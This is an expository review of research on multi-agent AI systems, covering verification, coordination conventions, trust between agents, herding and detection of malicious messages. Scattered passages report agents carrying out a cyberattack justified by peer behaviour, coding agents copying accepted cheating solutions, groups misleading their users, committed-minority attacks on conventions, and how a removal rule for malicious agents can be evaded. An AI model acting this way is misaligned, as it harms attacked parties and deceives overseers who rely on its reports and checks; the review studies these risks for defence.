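Zhou and colleagues also report a certificate for 300 vehicles, obtained without extra computation by reusing the one for three. As stated, their theorem about reuse doesn't cover this case, because it requires every vehicle in the new line to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible when the new line is longer. A version for identical vehicles may well be provable, since conditions like the one above concern only a vehicle and its neighbors, but the claim about 300 vehicles needs that proof.

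These proofs also apply to a model, a network that approximates how the vehicles move. In their 2025 paper, Zhou, Wu and colleagues measured the model's largest error on a grid of test points and added an allowance for the space between the points. The certificate must then satisfy its condition by at least that margin. This works better than the formula for the drones because the margin absorbs the error at every step, so the errors don't accumulate over 200 steps. However, it requires knowing how abruptly the real vehicles can respond, and the 2026 paper leaves delays and outside disturbances to future work.

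### What learning supplies

In these experiments, the agents' behavior and sometimes a candidate proof were learned, but the guarantees came from a separate program that checks what was learned without assuming it is correct. If a network learns a bad certificate, Marabou rejects it, and the researchers lose some computing time. Farooq and Iqbal's method has no such safeguard when it copies a network into a tree. If the tree leaves out a dangerous behavior of the network, PRISM can still approve the tree, and only simulation might reveal the behavior.

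A tree or a certificate describes one version of a controller, so engineers have to repeat the check after retraining. A shield instead restricts whatever policy is behind it, which is why agents could learn safely under the contracts. But those contracts assume that every partner has a matching shield, so a robot from another company that joined the team would void the guarantee.

Team size is another limit. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states. They also argue that learned certificates shift the burden of verification to the certificate network, which someone must then verify, with the usual problems of scale.

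Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that training agents first and verifying them afterward gives brittle results when goals or surroundings change. He adds that shields and certificates either depend on an accurate model of the relevant dangers or on fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. His example is a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has no data about the forklifts that use that route. Delgrange proposes that agents keep measuring how reliable their models are, so that the verifier can mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has gathered enough data. So far this is a research agenda, without experiments on teams.

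## Experiments on conventions that agents form among themselves

Two teams of drones that learn their signals separately may use the same symbol for different things, so drones from different teams can mislead each other even though each team works well on its own. Agents from different companies can have the same problem when they first interact. Some researchers try to build agents that can work with unfamiliar partners from the start. Others study what happens when agents develop shared conventions by interacting with each other.

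### Partners and strangers in Hanabi

Much of the first kind of research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The cards come in five colors and are numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to lay down each color in order, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, such as which of their cards are blue. Hints are limited and a third wrong play ends the game, so players benefit from conventions that give each hint extra meaning.

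Agents usually learn the game through self-play, practicing with copies of themselves. Cross-play pairs them with agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it as "play your second card".

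The cause is easier to see in a simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time in training. But the nine are interchangeable, so agents from two separate training runs will match only about one time in nine. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would always have scored 0.9.

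Other-Play trains agents to make that safer choice. Self-play looks for two policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximize the expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ,

where a relabeling renames things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colors separately for each player, so a secret meaning for the fifth color no longer works. Hu and colleagues also tried it together with an extra training task, predicting which cards are safe to play.

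| Training | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column barely changes, so a team's results with its own members barely indicate how it will do with strangers. Some private codes also remained after the shuffling. For example, one agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are named. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

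Later methods reduced the gap further. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a cross-play score of 20.41, against 17.36 for Other-Play, though its agents scored about 3 points less with their own partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) offers a proof that if training rewards agents strongly enough for keeping their choices varied, separate runs of a simple learning method always arrive at the same policy. Agents from different runs then play together as well as agents from the same run, though the shared policy isn't always the best one available.

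Most of these tests rerun one program with different random numbers, but agents that are really strangers would be written by different programmers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in their technical details. In the card game Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is reassuring, but it covers only one game and the case where all the programmers have agreed to use Other-Play.

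### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can use their general knowledge to guess what a stranger will do, but this doesn't always help. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signaling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

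Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own choice as the usual or natural one. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. After being told this, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always made the safe choice. The larger models also made it consistently once everyone had received the same short statement of general principles for coordinating.

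The newest models do very well in some much more complicated games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would cooperate with independently written ones. The models could test and revise a program, but only by having it play with a copy of itself. The table gives results for Yokai and for one layout of the kitchen game Overcooked V2 in which partners have to form a convention during play.

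| Method | Kitchen, own partner | Kitchen, other run | Yokai, own partner | Yokai, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The programs also worked with those written by other companies' models. On one layout, however, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 when paired with copies of themselves and 120 when paired with each other. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, so it is unlikely to have memorized solutions. In Hanabi, the models' programs fell short of the best trained agents unless the researchers combined the two approaches.

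Better models alone may not solve the problem. Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more compatible programs, but in the cat-and-dog game GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The ability to test and revise a program may explain part of the difference. The result is also ordinary code, which helps with assurance because engineers can read it before it interacts with an unfamiliar agent.

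### The naming game

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can develop a convention as they go. Researchers study this with the naming game, which Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran with language models as follows:

1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters, in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions.
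3. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a group, and no reward depends on what the whole group does. Yet populations of each of the four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents did so too, as did groups that could choose from 26 letters.

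All the letters earn the same reward, so each should become the convention equally often, but some did so much more often than others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By their third interaction they chose it 56.3 percent of the time. The bias came from how the model reacted to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 percent of the time, but an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45.1 percent of the time. Differences like this one accumulate as agents copy each other. Engineers who tested agents only before their first interaction would have missed the bias.

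### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". With two words, each remembered interaction can take four forms, so a full memory of five interactions can take at most 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. This is few enough that the researchers could record how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations.

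Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In groups of 24, Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", although the models' initial preferences were nearly identical.

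Larger groups were more predictable. In small groups, a few early matches can decide the winner by luck. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For very large groups, an equation predicts the result:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. So engineers can sometimes calculate what a population of language models will do if its task is as small as this one. A pilot with 20 agents could still produce a different result from a deployment with 10,000.

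### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In most real systems, each agent interacts with only some of the others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, using the same recorded probabilities. When each agent had only four fixed neighbors, agreement took up to 12 times as long as when any agent could meet any other.

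The network also occasionally changed the result. GPT-4o populations chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5 percent of runs when all agents could meet, but chose "short" in at least 94.5 percent when each agent had four neighbors. Llama populations of these sizes never agreed on "young" or "old" when all agents could meet, but always did when each had four neighbors. That agreement disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbors, so it depended on agents keeping the same ones.

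*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that memory also affects coordination, based on 432 runs with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that each had three neighbors. In networks without tight clusters, pairs matched 99.6 percent of the time at the end when agents remembered two interactions, but only 85.2 percent when they remembered ten, because longer memories preserved outdated choices.

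In clustered networks, pairs still matched about 90 percent of the time, but different clusters often kept different letters. An operator who tracked only how often pairs matched could wrongly conclude that the whole group shared one convention. The agents that connected clusters did worst, because their neighbors followed different conventions.

### Overturning a settled convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always use the same name. Flint Ashery and colleagues added such agents to populations that had already settled on a different name. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) in a Llama 3 population to 67 percent in a Llama 2 population. The share also depended on the names, because a name that populations tend to choose anyway is harder to displace. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favored name without any committed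 agents.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tracked 24 agents, running on Qwen3-32B, that all used the same name until six of them began to insist on another. After 162 interactions, an average of 13.5 per agent, all 24 used the new name. Each failed match with one of the six had given another agent a reason to switch.

That was a single run, chosen as an illustration. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven of the benchmark's twelve models. It was 20 percent committed agents for two models and 30 percent or more for the other five. Estimates from experiments with people fall between 21 and 25 percent, so human results are a poor guide to how stable a group of agents will be.

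The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. In a network of 10,000 agents, a few of them very well connected, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share needed was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they held random ones, and 35 percent when they held the least connected. They point out that such an attack requires no hacking or false messages, only committed agents in well-connected positions. For a manufacturer, a trading platform that deals with hundreds of suppliers would be one such position.

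### Whether the models only repeat their training data

In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that language models may be reproducing a known result, since their training data includes descriptions of the naming game. They described the game to a model and asked it three questions. The model identified it as a coordination game, answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it, and predicted rapid agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep whatever name last worked.

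In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models had described a game between two players. When asked directly, every model they tested assumed it had a single partner. If agents kept the first letter that succeeded, as the model recommended, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Models following a script for reaching agreement also would not give up an established letter because a minority insisted on another. The models' training text could not specify which letter should win, yet different models favored different letters.

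This is a good answer to the claim that models replay a known outcome. It is less effective against the weaker claim that models learned a rule from text, such as "choose what your partners have been choosing", and that following this rule produces the convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that almost exactly this rule predicted their agents' choices well. But the main results would hold even if the weaker claim were true, because a population that follows a learned rule can still develop biases and tipping points that no text has described.

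Bin Tareaf found a different shortcut, in which agents matched by choosing the first name on a list they had all seen in the same order. In five models, they did this in every one of the first 20 interactions, which looked like recall. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, the agents in all five models still agreed, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. They also still agreed on the same name, so much of the coordination came from a preference that copies of one model share but agents from different companies may not.

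### When a convention is a norm

People often keep to a norm because others would react badly if they didn't. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm, none of which requires knowing how the agents work inside:

- The agents' behavior becomes more alike.
- The pattern depends on agents rewarding or punishing each other, or did so earlier in the same group.
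- Similar groups can settle on different patterns.

Animals that all drink at the only water hole fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behavior. High-speed trading firms fail the third because, although they affect each other's profits, competition always pushes them toward the highest possible speed.

The naming game with 24 agents passes all three tests, though it passes the third only weakly because some names are strongly favored. In groups large enough that the same word always wins, the game fails the third test, so by this definition a convention can stop being a norm just because the group has grown. A company can predict the next group's convention from one trial of the right size only when a single outcome is possible. If it dislikes that outcome, it will have to change the models or the way they interact.

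Anagnou and Salge also point out that the experimenters gave the agents their goal, which was to earn points for matching. A real purchasing agent might have instructions to get a good deal while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. Nobody can predict from a payoff table which conventions thousands of such agents will form.

### Agreement and correctness

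No letter is wrong in the naming game. A population can match 100 percent of the time on any of them, and its success rate would be the same if all the agents switched to the same new letter at once. The rate measures how well agents predict each other. This is valuable because a supplier's agent and a purchasing agent will have fewer misunderstandings if they both use "tested" in the same way.

Suppose a supplier's agent begins to write "tested" when the laboratory has received a batch of metal but not yet reported on it, and a purchasing agent learns to release payment on that word. Each agent can now predict the other perfectly, but untested metal goes into rockets. More transactions would strengthen the habit, because each one looks like a success to both agents. To find the error, someone has to compare the word with what happened in the laboratory.

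Agents can also treat other agents' behavior as a reason to do something harmful. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents' written reasoning included an argument for continuing because their peers were doing it.

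## Experiments on how language-model agents trust one another

An agent that shares a convention with its partner can interpret the word "tested", but it must still decide whether to rely on the partner's claim or spend resources checking it. Several research groups have measured how language models make this choice and how much they lose when the partner is wrong. Others have tried to compute trust scores that would determine the choice.

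### A game in which checking costs a coin

Chen had four agents, A, B, C and D, play a series of escape games. To escape, one of them has to announce a four-part password, and each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic problem. Each agent sees only its own problem. For the other three parts, it sees which agents vouch for an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

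- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another problem and solve it
- volunteer a password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing.

A, B and C ran on the model Chen was testing. D followed a script that determined when its answers were wrong. Nobody told the other agents about these errors, so they could notice one only when a check produced a different answer or a volunteer died.

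Some models simply check more than others, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The normal version carried a running summary from game to game. If it checked less than the forgetful version, Chen counted the difference as trust. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
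|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4 mini, which checked little to begin with, cut its checking by about 40 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The agents' written reasoning fits these results. One Opus agent wrote that games 3 to 10 had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

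But these figures include checks of every teammate, and two of each agent's three teammates were copies of itself. Chen also reports what share of the checks went to D's problem, so checks of D can be separated from checks of the copies. Opus's checks of D fell from about 1.2 per game to 0.2. GPT-5.1 had hardly ever checked D, and its checks fell from about 0.2 per game to 0.06. So most of GPT-5.1's "trust" was a growing reliance on the team as a whole, including its own copies.

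The models also stopped checking based on little evidence. Ten games without an error rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### How trust broke and recovered

In one version, D was right in the first three games, wrong in games 4 and 5, and right again through game 11. Opus averaged 2.51 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 compared with 2.20. The 2.51 and 2.87 averages include the three games before D's first error, so the increase after the errors was probably larger.

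A single failure in the first game had more varied effects. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a perfect partner but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did without memory. Chen describes Sonnet as having become warier too, but its 2.19 checks per game are virtually the same as the 2.20 it made with a perfect partner.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After that one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 47 percent of its checks at D, up from 7 percent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3 to 27 percent. Opus and Sonnet continued to direct about a quarter of their checks at D. So when a model like Opus becomes more cautious after a failure, it also spends money checking teammates that never made a mistake.

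Chen then gave D two failures each time and varied only when they happened.

| Model | D's failures | Checks per game | Share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | games 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | games 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | games 1 and 2 | 2.13 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | games 1 and 5 | 2.11 | 24% |

Two failures in a row made agents much more suspicious of D than two failures spread apart, although the total amount of checking hardly changed. A beta reputation score can't produce this pattern, because nine good games and two bad ones give 10/13, or 0.77, in any order. A score that gave recent games more weight would rate the partner that failed in game 5 lower. Chen attributes the pattern to agents carrying their memory as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two scattered ones rarely do.

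The version in which D failed in games 4 and 5 fits this less well. Opus aimed only 27 percent of its checks at D on average, and 39 percent in the last three games. When D failed in games 1 and 2 instead, Opus was still aiming 55 percent of its checks at D in the last three games. Three good games at the start seem to have made Opus trust D more, even after the failures, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted the other way and were more suspicious of a partner that failed after a good start.

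An operator could see such effects after an outage. Agents might distrust a component long after it has had a burst of errors and been repaired, while overlooking one that makes as many errors spread out over time. Chen suggests that operators track which agents check which others, since ordinary logs contain this information.

### Is constant checking the worst policy?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, had the lowest score in all six versions of the game. When D was reliable, Flash earned 0.86 coins per game out of a possible 4, while GPT-5.1 earned 3.80. When D sometimes failed, 99 percent of Flash's deaths happened in rounds when nobody volunteered, and 1 percent came from wrong passwords. Chen concludes that making agents check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy.

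The game's rules strongly influence this result. Agents pay for checks with the same coins that make up their score, and somebody dies in every undecided round. When D was reliable, each of the six models outscored every model that checked more. GPT-5.4 mini learned little trust but still beat both Claude models because it checked little from the start. These results are therefore good evidence that unnecessary checking lowers scores, but weak evidence that the other models succeeded because they learned to trust.

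D also never failed strategically. It followed a fixed schedule, with at most three failures in eleven games. A partner that stayed honest for ten games to reduce checking, then lied in the eleventh, would have done the most damage to the models with the best scores. Even D's scheduled failures changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins with a reliable D but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet earned 3.08 and 2.71 under the same conditions.

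Chen ran each model five times with a reliable D and ten times with each failure schedule, always using one- and two-digit arithmetic. The results cover six models in one small game, and all three companies have since released newer models. The method should stay useful longer than these results, because anyone with ordinary access to a model can repeat it before putting the model on a team.

How much checking is sensible depends on what a check costs, c, what an undetected error costs, L, and how likely the error is, p. A check that always finds the error pays for itself if

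p × L > c.

If a laboratory test costs $500 and a bad batch would cost $1 million, the manufacturer should test unless bad batches are rarer than one in 2,000. Eleven games of good behavior are far too few to show a rate that low. Most checks would be a waste for an internal memo that someone will read anyway.

### Following the crowd

Agents can also rely on what other agents chose, without seeing why they chose it. Economists call this herding, and it can be perfectly rational. In the standard model, agents choose in turn between two options. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. If the first two agents choose the same option, the third should follow them even if its own clue disagrees, since two clues outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everybody after it, so no later clue has any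 effect. The group settles on the wrong option with probability

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.16.

That is better than the 30 percent error rate of an agent alone, but herding still loses nearly all of the group's information. If 101 agents wrote down their clues before seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 70,000 times.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a version of Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this independently, while 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of those groups saw the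 songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most popular songs at the top. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of the recommendations in a group that saw the counts, p(i), with its share among independent agents, q(i):

D = Σ p(i) log (p(i) / q(i)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares are identical and grows steeply as they differ more. If independent agents like two songs equally, a 60–40 split gives 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

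The models' divergence averaged about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also ordered by popularity. The choices of the first 30 agents in a group predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for 12 of the 13 models when the list was in random order and for all 13 when it was ordered by popularity. In the human data, popularity drifted back toward the songs that people liked independently, which happened less in the models' groups.

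The comparison with people is rough, since the people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Music also has no correct answer, so an unusual hit isn't a mistake. The agents did look at the evidence, in the sense that they read lyrics before recommending a song, but the counts influenced which lyrics they read, and a song that nobody opens can't get a recommendation. Purchasing agents that open only the catalogs of suppliers with many orders could miss a better supplier in the same way, even if they read those catalogs carefully.

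More capable models herded less. When the list was ordered by popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged from it more than eight times as much. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic laboratory studies of investor herding with language models. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), those models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. The survey calls the evidence on herding unsettled and notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied a standard measure of herding to agents' trades in live markets, where outsiders can verify the records.

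### When the others are wrong

Whether an agent should follow its peers depends on whether they are right, and models aren't very good at judging that. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), agents were most likely to change their answers when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. When the peers' answers were presented in the most persuasive way, agents switched 63 percent of the time, and the group's accuracy was only 29 percent. Instructions about how much to follow others had little effect. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that makes the final decision after hearing from others. It became less accurate as its misleading peers became more numerous or more capable, or wrote longer arguments.

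Peers can also correct mistakes, but *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that they do this less readily than they introduce new ones. One likely reason is that developers train models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues suggest that agents are then agreeable to each other too.

The rate at which agents copy one another is a poor guide to whether their copying is informed. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents guessed positions on a grid and could see their neighbors' earlier guesses. Two kinds of language-model agent copied a neighbor 77 and 86 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people. Simple statistical learners copied about 75 percent of the time, so frequent copying was not itself the problem. The language models' copying was the least closely related to how well a guess had scored.

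AI agents are more likely to copy a bad example if it has been approved. Sumer Vaid showed coding agents a cheating solution that had already passed, and 94 percent of them then cheated too, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026).

Agreement among agents can be misleading even if every message is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read selected accurate facts and drew a conclusion the facts did not establish. Such unsupported conclusions could survive a majority vote among five agents, and in a separate test they could survive review by a judge that could see both the original facts and the five reports. A judge may accept a coherent explanation when it should ask for the missing evidence.

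Some results are encouraging. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate because agents with the correct answer had the most influence. This is plausible because an agent can check a proposed solution by itself. Agents can't check political statements this way, and on those their opinions often drifted toward the political right. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave groups of newer models impossible programming tasks and a shared message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code or the test before endorsing it. In one group, an agent found a contradiction in the task, a second confirmed it before warning the rest, and a third checked again before closing the job.

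The difference from the song experiment is partly in what the agents passed on. A reader can check a message that identifies a faulty line of code by looking at that line, but has nothing to check a popularity count against. A manufacturer could make its agents' claims checkable in the same way by having them send the laboratory's file whenever they claim a batch is sound.

Another remedy is to ask agents for their judgments before they read each other's. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) recommends this after comparing groups of agents with the same agents working alone. In 98 of 108 runs, the groups ended up with less variety of opinion than the solo agents, although the solo agents also lost 44 percent of theirs. Three different instructions to resist this loss mostly delayed it by about one round.

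Anthropic ran experiments in which each agent held part of the information that a group needed for a decision. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the experiments, reports that even the best groups chose correctly only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. Telling agents to be more suspicious made them dismiss correct objections from other agents, while more openness made the group easier to manipulate.

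### Trust and exposure

Trust also affects how much information an agent shares. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations between an agent that holds sensitive information and one that needs some of it for a task. In one example, a project manager's agent asks about personnel costs for a budget but needs only the total, say $50,000 a month. A more forthcoming answer adds the average salary for each role, which reveals a person's pay if nobody else has that role. The most forthcoming answer lists names and salaries.

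The researchers set the holder's trust in the other agent at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and created 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. They ran 1,488 conversations with four families of models and three software frameworks. Their main measure was

over-exposure rate = conversations that revealed more than the task required / all conversations.

Higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks but also raised the over-exposure rate, by amounts that varied across models and frameworks. Xu and colleagues call this the trust-vulnerability paradox.

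The word "paradox" is a little too strong, because the setup partly builds in the result. The trust setting adjusts how strictly the holder refuses requests and how much detail it adds, and agents with looser rules and longer answers will naturally reveal more. The experiment is more informative about how much the same setting affects different models, but the data for that are limited too. If the conversations covered all 684 combinations of scenario, trust level, model and framework, there were about two for each. Unlike in Chen's game, the holder's trust didn't come from experience, so the study can't establish whether agents that have worked together for months start to overshare.

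Still, the results show a risk that Chen's game leaves out. An agent that relies on a partner doesn't have to check its claims, but it may also start to treat the partner as entitled to information. Believing a partner and sharing information with it are separate decisions. The manufacturer may have excellent reasons to believe its supplier's delivery dates without having any reason to send it the payroll.

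Xu and colleagues tried two defenses. One splits a secret into pieces so that no single agent can reveal all of it, and the other adds a guardian agent that supervises disclosures. Both reduced over-exposure and made it depend less on the trust setting. Splitting the secret also doesn't require agents to judge their partners correctly, because an agent can't reveal a piece it doesn't have.

### Reading a model's attention

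In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) try to detect untrustworthy messages from a language model's attention weights. As the model reads, components called attention heads give each earlier piece of text a weight that determines how much the model draws on it. They noticed that these weights were generally higher for untrustworthy messages, and that different heads reacted to different faults.

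Their method, A-Trust, works as follows:

1. They collected more than 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the rest had exactly one of six faults: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
2. They fed each message to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For a message of n pieces with weights α₁ to αₙ, a head's score is (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n). Averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers per message.
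3. They trained six simple statistical classifiers, one for each fault, to recognize it from the 32 numbers.
4. In use, the system blocks a message if any of the six scores passes its threshold. If the score for factual accuracy is in an uncertain range, the system asks another model with access to Google Search.

The experiments used small teams of agents under four kinds of attack, all of which corrupt agents or the messages between them. The two comparison methods were asking a model to rate each message directly and measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model.

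| Method | Malicious messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 77–90% | 7–10% |
| Asking a model | 50–68% | 4–10% |
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% |

He et al. infer that a model's attention contains more information about trustworthiness than the model expresses when asked. That could be true, but the test behind this claim compared Llama's attention with GPT-4o's ratings. The attention classifiers had also been trained on thousands of labeled examples of these faults, while GPT-4o had not.

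The defense reduced the damage. In one physics test, agents got 39.6 percent of questions wrong without an attack, 74.5 percent wrong when an attacker injected errors, and 49.1 percent wrong with both the attack and the defense. The defense thus prevented nearly three quarters of the extra errors. The paper reports that, without an attack, the defense lowers accuracy by under 2 percent in every setting, but its own results show a larger loss in six of the twelve settings, up to 4.1 percentage points on a programming test.

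False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use than the table suggests. The researchers chose thresholds that count a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If one message in a hundred were malicious, and the system flagged 84 percent of malicious messages and 8 percent of harmless ones, fewer than one in ten flagged messages would be malicious. Someone would have to review the flagged messages, or the team would lose about one harmless message in twelve.

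He and colleagues also track each agent and remove it if the system has flagged more than 80 percent of its messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every malicious agent in their tests and no honest ones. At the detection rates above, however, about 95 percent of an agent's messages would have to be malicious before the share flagged passed 80 percent on average. An agent that lied in half of its messages would have 46 percent flagged on average and would not be removed, although the filter would still stop most of the lies.

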